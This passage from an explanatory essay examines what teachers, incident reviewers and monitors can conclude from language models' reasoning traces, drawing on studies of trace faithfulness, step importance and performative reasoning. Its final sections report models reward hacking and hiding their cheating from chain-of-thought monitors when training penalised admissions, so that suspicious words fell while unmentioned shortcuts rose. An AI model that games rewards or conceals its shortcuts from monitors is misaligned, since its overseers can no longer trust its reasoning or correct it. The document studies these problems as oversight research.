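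A failed audit shows that the trace departed from a stated procedure, but two further experiments by Puduppully and colleagues suggest that it reveals little about where the answer came from. They trained one model on traces from unrelated problems. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems within the training range. A model trained to answer without a trace got 88% right, so the irrelevant traces evidently weren't helping.

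Another model was trained on traces with the tokens scrambled in roughly the first 30% of each. It never wrote a valid trace either, but on problems with 15 operations it scored 75%, compared with 25% for the model without traces. The trace helped a lot here, perhaps mostly through the sentences left intact. Every trace from both models fails the audit, although one model seems to depend on its trace and the other doesn't. Telling the models apart required a comparison with a model that writes no trace. Checking whether a single answer depends on its trace would require the kind of causal test described earlier.

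Passing an audit also doesn't show what caused the answer or guarantee that the answer is correct. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025) found that small models trained on correct traces often wrote a correct trace followed by a wrong answer. For Llama 3.2 1B, this happened in up to 52% of samples on one dataset and 95% on another, but in only 5.5% on a third.

Whether a departure from the procedure matters therefore depends on why the procedure exists. If the scoring rules exist only to produce the right number, the 29 flagged traces with right answers in the earlier table are false alarms. If a hospital requires every rule to be considered for every patient, all 29 are real failures that checking the answers would not have found.

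## What an overseer can conclude from a structured trace

Teachers, incident reviewers and monitoring programs read traces to decide whether to trust a model, correct it or stop it. What they can safely conclude depends on how they use the trace, because some uses need only checkable steps and others need steps that influenced the answer. The grading rubric shows the difference:

| Use | Question about the rubric | What the trace must provide |
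|---|---|---|
| Finding mistakes | Is a mark wrong, or is the sum wrong? | Steps specific enough to check against the student's work |
| Correcting a decision | If the teacher changes a mark, will the grade follow? | Steps that the answer depends on |
| Reconstructing an incident | Which mark led to a badly wrong grade? | Steps that the answer depends on, stored as the model wrote them |
| Detecting unstated reasons | Did a remark about the student's usual score affect the marks? | A record of everything that influenced the marks or the grade |

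### Finding mistakes

A reader can find mistakes in a trace even if the trace isn't faithful. For example, a mark that misreports the student's work is wrong whether or not the grade depended on it.

Structure is most useful here because named fields let a school line up a thousand gradings by criterion and notice that the model almost never awards the fourth one. A missing mark is also easier to spot than a criterion skipped in a paragraph, which can still read smoothly. Programs can run such checks with almost no computation, but the scoring-rule audit missed most wrong answers, and a mask can make nearly all wrong answers well-formed.

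People have to find the remaining errors, and the format of the trace may affect how well they do it. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compares six ways of laying out a model's reasoning. It starts with correct traces for nine problems and uses 42 altered versions, each with a single planted error. Participants find the error and then classify it, for example as a wrong calculation or a missing step.

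Planting errors makes the scoring unambiguous, but a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot because later steps are often consistent with them. On factual questions, the researchers could plant clean errors in only two of the six formats, so all six can be compared only on arithmetic and reasoning puzzles.

There is some demand for help with reviewing traces. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine users of reasoning models before building a tool for diagnosing errors in traces, and eight said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. But the participants were recruited from people who already knew these models well, so the survey is weak evidence about ordinary reviewers.

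A tidy trace might also make reviewers less careful. Four marks and a correct sum look like the work of a conscientious grader, the kind of plausibility Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. The worry is reasonable, but testing it would require showing people the same errors in prose and in named fields, then comparing their confidence and accuracy.

### Correcting a decision by editing a step

A teacher who corrects a mark in a model's trace needs the final grade to reflect the correction. Somov and colleagues found that small models' grades don't reliably follow such edits, so software should calculate the grade from the marks wherever it can. Otherwise, the teacher has to check the grade after every edit.

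Even a successful edit corrects only one decision. The model's parameters stay the same, so it may make the same mistake on the next essay.

### Judging which steps mattered

After a badly wrong decision, a reviewer will usually read the trace and pick out the step that seems to have caused it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested a version of this skill in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, using free-text traces from two large models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-32B. They deleted one sentence from the reasoning and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence changed in meaning, they counted it as dependent on the deleted sentence.

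Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Every question showed four earlier sentences, and the participant chose the one whose removal they thought had changed the later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but only 40% of those popular choices were right. Neither experience with AI nor spending longer on a question made a significant difference. For Qwen3-32B, the average was 20.9%, below chance, which suggests that people's intuitions misled them.

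The printed example makes the result look less alarming for incident reviews. In a problem about a runner, the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." A reader might reasonably choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of each sprint, but the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Removing that sentence changed what the model wrote next, but the sentence probably had little to do with how the model solved the problem, because the length was still in the question. The experiment shows that people are bad at predicting how a model's text will continue, but it is weaker evidence that they can't identify the step behind a wrong answer.

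Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured effects on the final answer instead, mostly in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters solving mathematics problems. At each step, they had the model finish the solution 50 times and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is the change in that probability:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

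where s is the text so far, V is the probability before step a, and Q is the probability after it. They call a step consequential if it almost certainly changed the probability by more than 10 percentage points.

Steps that look alike can differ greatly on this measure. In one geometry solution, a step suggesting a possible error in the problem setup had no effect. After a later step suggested that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

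Du and colleagues then tested whether language models, not people, could identify consequential steps from the text. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model's traces, only 1.8% of steps were consequential. The best judge without special training had 27 billion parameters, and its score was about a ninth of the highest that noise in the measurements would allow. Training judges for the task helped, but mainly on solutions that ended in a wrong answer:

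| Final answer | Share of the trained judges' top-ranked steps that were consequential | Approximate limit set by noise |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The top-ranked steps are the 0.5% that a judge rated most important. The results for wrong answers seem encouraging, since most incident reviews start from a wrong answer. But Du and colleagues point out that the line giving the final answer is often consequential in those solutions, and a judge can learn to flag that line without understanding the reasoning. Without thinking mode, about half of the wrong answers became likely mainly through a single step. If that step is the last line, the reasoning above it may look sound and not explain why the model got the answer wrong.

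A step with a low importance score can still affect the answer. Suppose a grading model marks the second criterion false every time it grades a particular essay. Because the model always writes that mark, writing it doesn't change the likely grade, and its importance score is zero. But changing the mark by hand could still change the grade.

For incident reviews, experiments are better than reading the trace, and structure reduces the number of completions they require. Measuring a 100-step prose solution this way takes about 5,000 completions, while a record with four marks and a grade takes fewer than 300. The reviewer can also flip each mark and compare the new grade with the sum. With a small model on local hardware, the reviewer can do this for a single incident if the school has kept the exact prompt, model version and settings. An organization with a duty to keep records therefore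 needs to keep those as well as the trace.

### Traces that continue after the answer is settled

A monitor meant to stop a model must also detect when the model has reached its decision, which can happen before the text shows it. *Reasoning Theater* studies this timing mainly in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS. The researchers tried to predict the final answer at points throughout each trace in three ways: by probing the network's internal activity, by forcing the model to answer immediately, and by giving another language model only the text so far.

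On general-knowledge questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate long before the text-reading monitor could predict the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of all three methods rose at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was still working out the answer as it wrote. GPT-OSS showed a clearer gap even on these questions.

Smaller models settled on an answer later. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe's accuracy on the general-knowledge questions started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the trace.

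In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, four of them small, on seven benchmarks. After each step, they used the network's internal layers to estimate the probability the model assigned to the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this was above 30%. They also checked whether that answer had already appeared in the text. The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Two unrelated signals, each positive half the time, would agree on 50%.

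Agreement in the small models ranged from 57% for Qwen3.5-9B to 73% for Llama 3.1 8B, but the task mattered more than the model. Llama's agreement was 91% on a set of logic problems and 28% on a planning task.

Li and colleagues classify 58% of the mismatches as "confabulated steps", in which the internal signal has stopped changing but the model keeps writing. Two experiments support the idea that much of this text is unnecessary:

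- Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points.
- Cutting the trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step.

The position of the cut might explain part of the second result, because a later cut leaves the model with more of its reasoning.

These experiments are more convincing than the 58% figure. The paper's definition of the category requires the two signals to disagree while the internal one barely moves, so an internal signal that stays low could qualify as well as one that stays high. Li and colleagues also report that 85% of these events occurred without "premature convergence", their term for a signal that locks onto the answer at least two steps before the model writes it. Because the signal tracks only the correct answer, a model that had settled on a wrong one would look undecided.

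All of these traces were free prose. A schema with required fields could make unnecessary steps more common, since the model has to fill every field even when it could answer immediately. A schema with exactly four steps may also be too short for a hard problem. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a trace with a fixed number of steps can't support a search whose length depends on the problem.

Waiting for a suspicious step in the trace is risky when a monitor has to prevent a harmful action, so the monitor should also check the action itself before the software carries it out.

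### Reasons the model did not state

A schema has fields only for the reasons its author foresaw. The rubric has no field for the remark that the student usually scores about 7, so marks influenced by it can still pass every check on form and arithmetic.

A model reasoning in free prose could state such a reason, but it may not, and the steps it does write may have little effect on its answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, 100 accounts of personal conflicts in which most readers had judged the author to be in the wrong. When they added a cue to the prompt suggesting that the author was not in the wrong, the share of answers that agreed with the cue rose from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. In most cases, the cue seems to have made the answer nearly certain before the model wrote anything.

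An "other influences" field would let the model record reasons that the trace's designers had not foreseen. The field is easy to add, but an empty one would be weak evidence that nothing else had influenced the model, and it might still reassure readers.

A better method is for the school to grade the same essays with and without the remark about past scores and compare the marks, which doesn't rely on the model to disclose anything. Structured records make this easy because a program can count the marks that changed in each direction. But the comparison works only for influences that someone already suspects, and a single changed mark could be random variation if the model samples its output.

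### How pressure on a trace changes what it discloses

Free-text traces can be valuable for catching misconduct. *CoT Monitoring* (OpenAI, 2025) reported that a monitor that read o3-mini's reasoning was far better at detecting cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only actions and outputs. GPT-4o worked as the monitor even though it is weaker than o3-mini.

The OpenAI researchers found that training models against the monitor's verdicts could produce more capable and better-aligned agents, but only when the training pressure was low. A model penalized for admitting to cheating can avoid the penalty by cheating less or by hiding it more often.

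*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. The model's open discussion of reward hacking fell by 61%, while the share of its reward hacks that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

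Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% refers to the frequency of words associated with hacking. Over the same period, features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. If those features track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start of training:

| | Start of training | End of training |
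|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse. Unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, although the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning remained useful to read. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in suspicious words.

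Google describes this as a small training run that was not part of any production model. "Small" refers to the run rather than the model, so the case shows what training pressure can do but is not evidence of how models below 9 billion parameters behave.

Researchers have not shown that constrained decoding has the same effect. A mask doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can't learn from it to conceal anything. But the mask can still block a disclosure in the output it covers. If a field allows only "true" or "false", the model can't add that the student's past scores influenced it, although it might mention this without the mask.

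Training a model to follow a schema changes its parameters. Rewarding valid JSON favors outputs that may have no room for admissions, though it doesn't penalize admissions directly. The model might then disclose less even when it can write freely again, but this is an open question. Researchers could test it by planting the remark about past scores, asking the model to grade in prose before and after the training, and counting how often the remark changes the marks without appearing in the reasoning.
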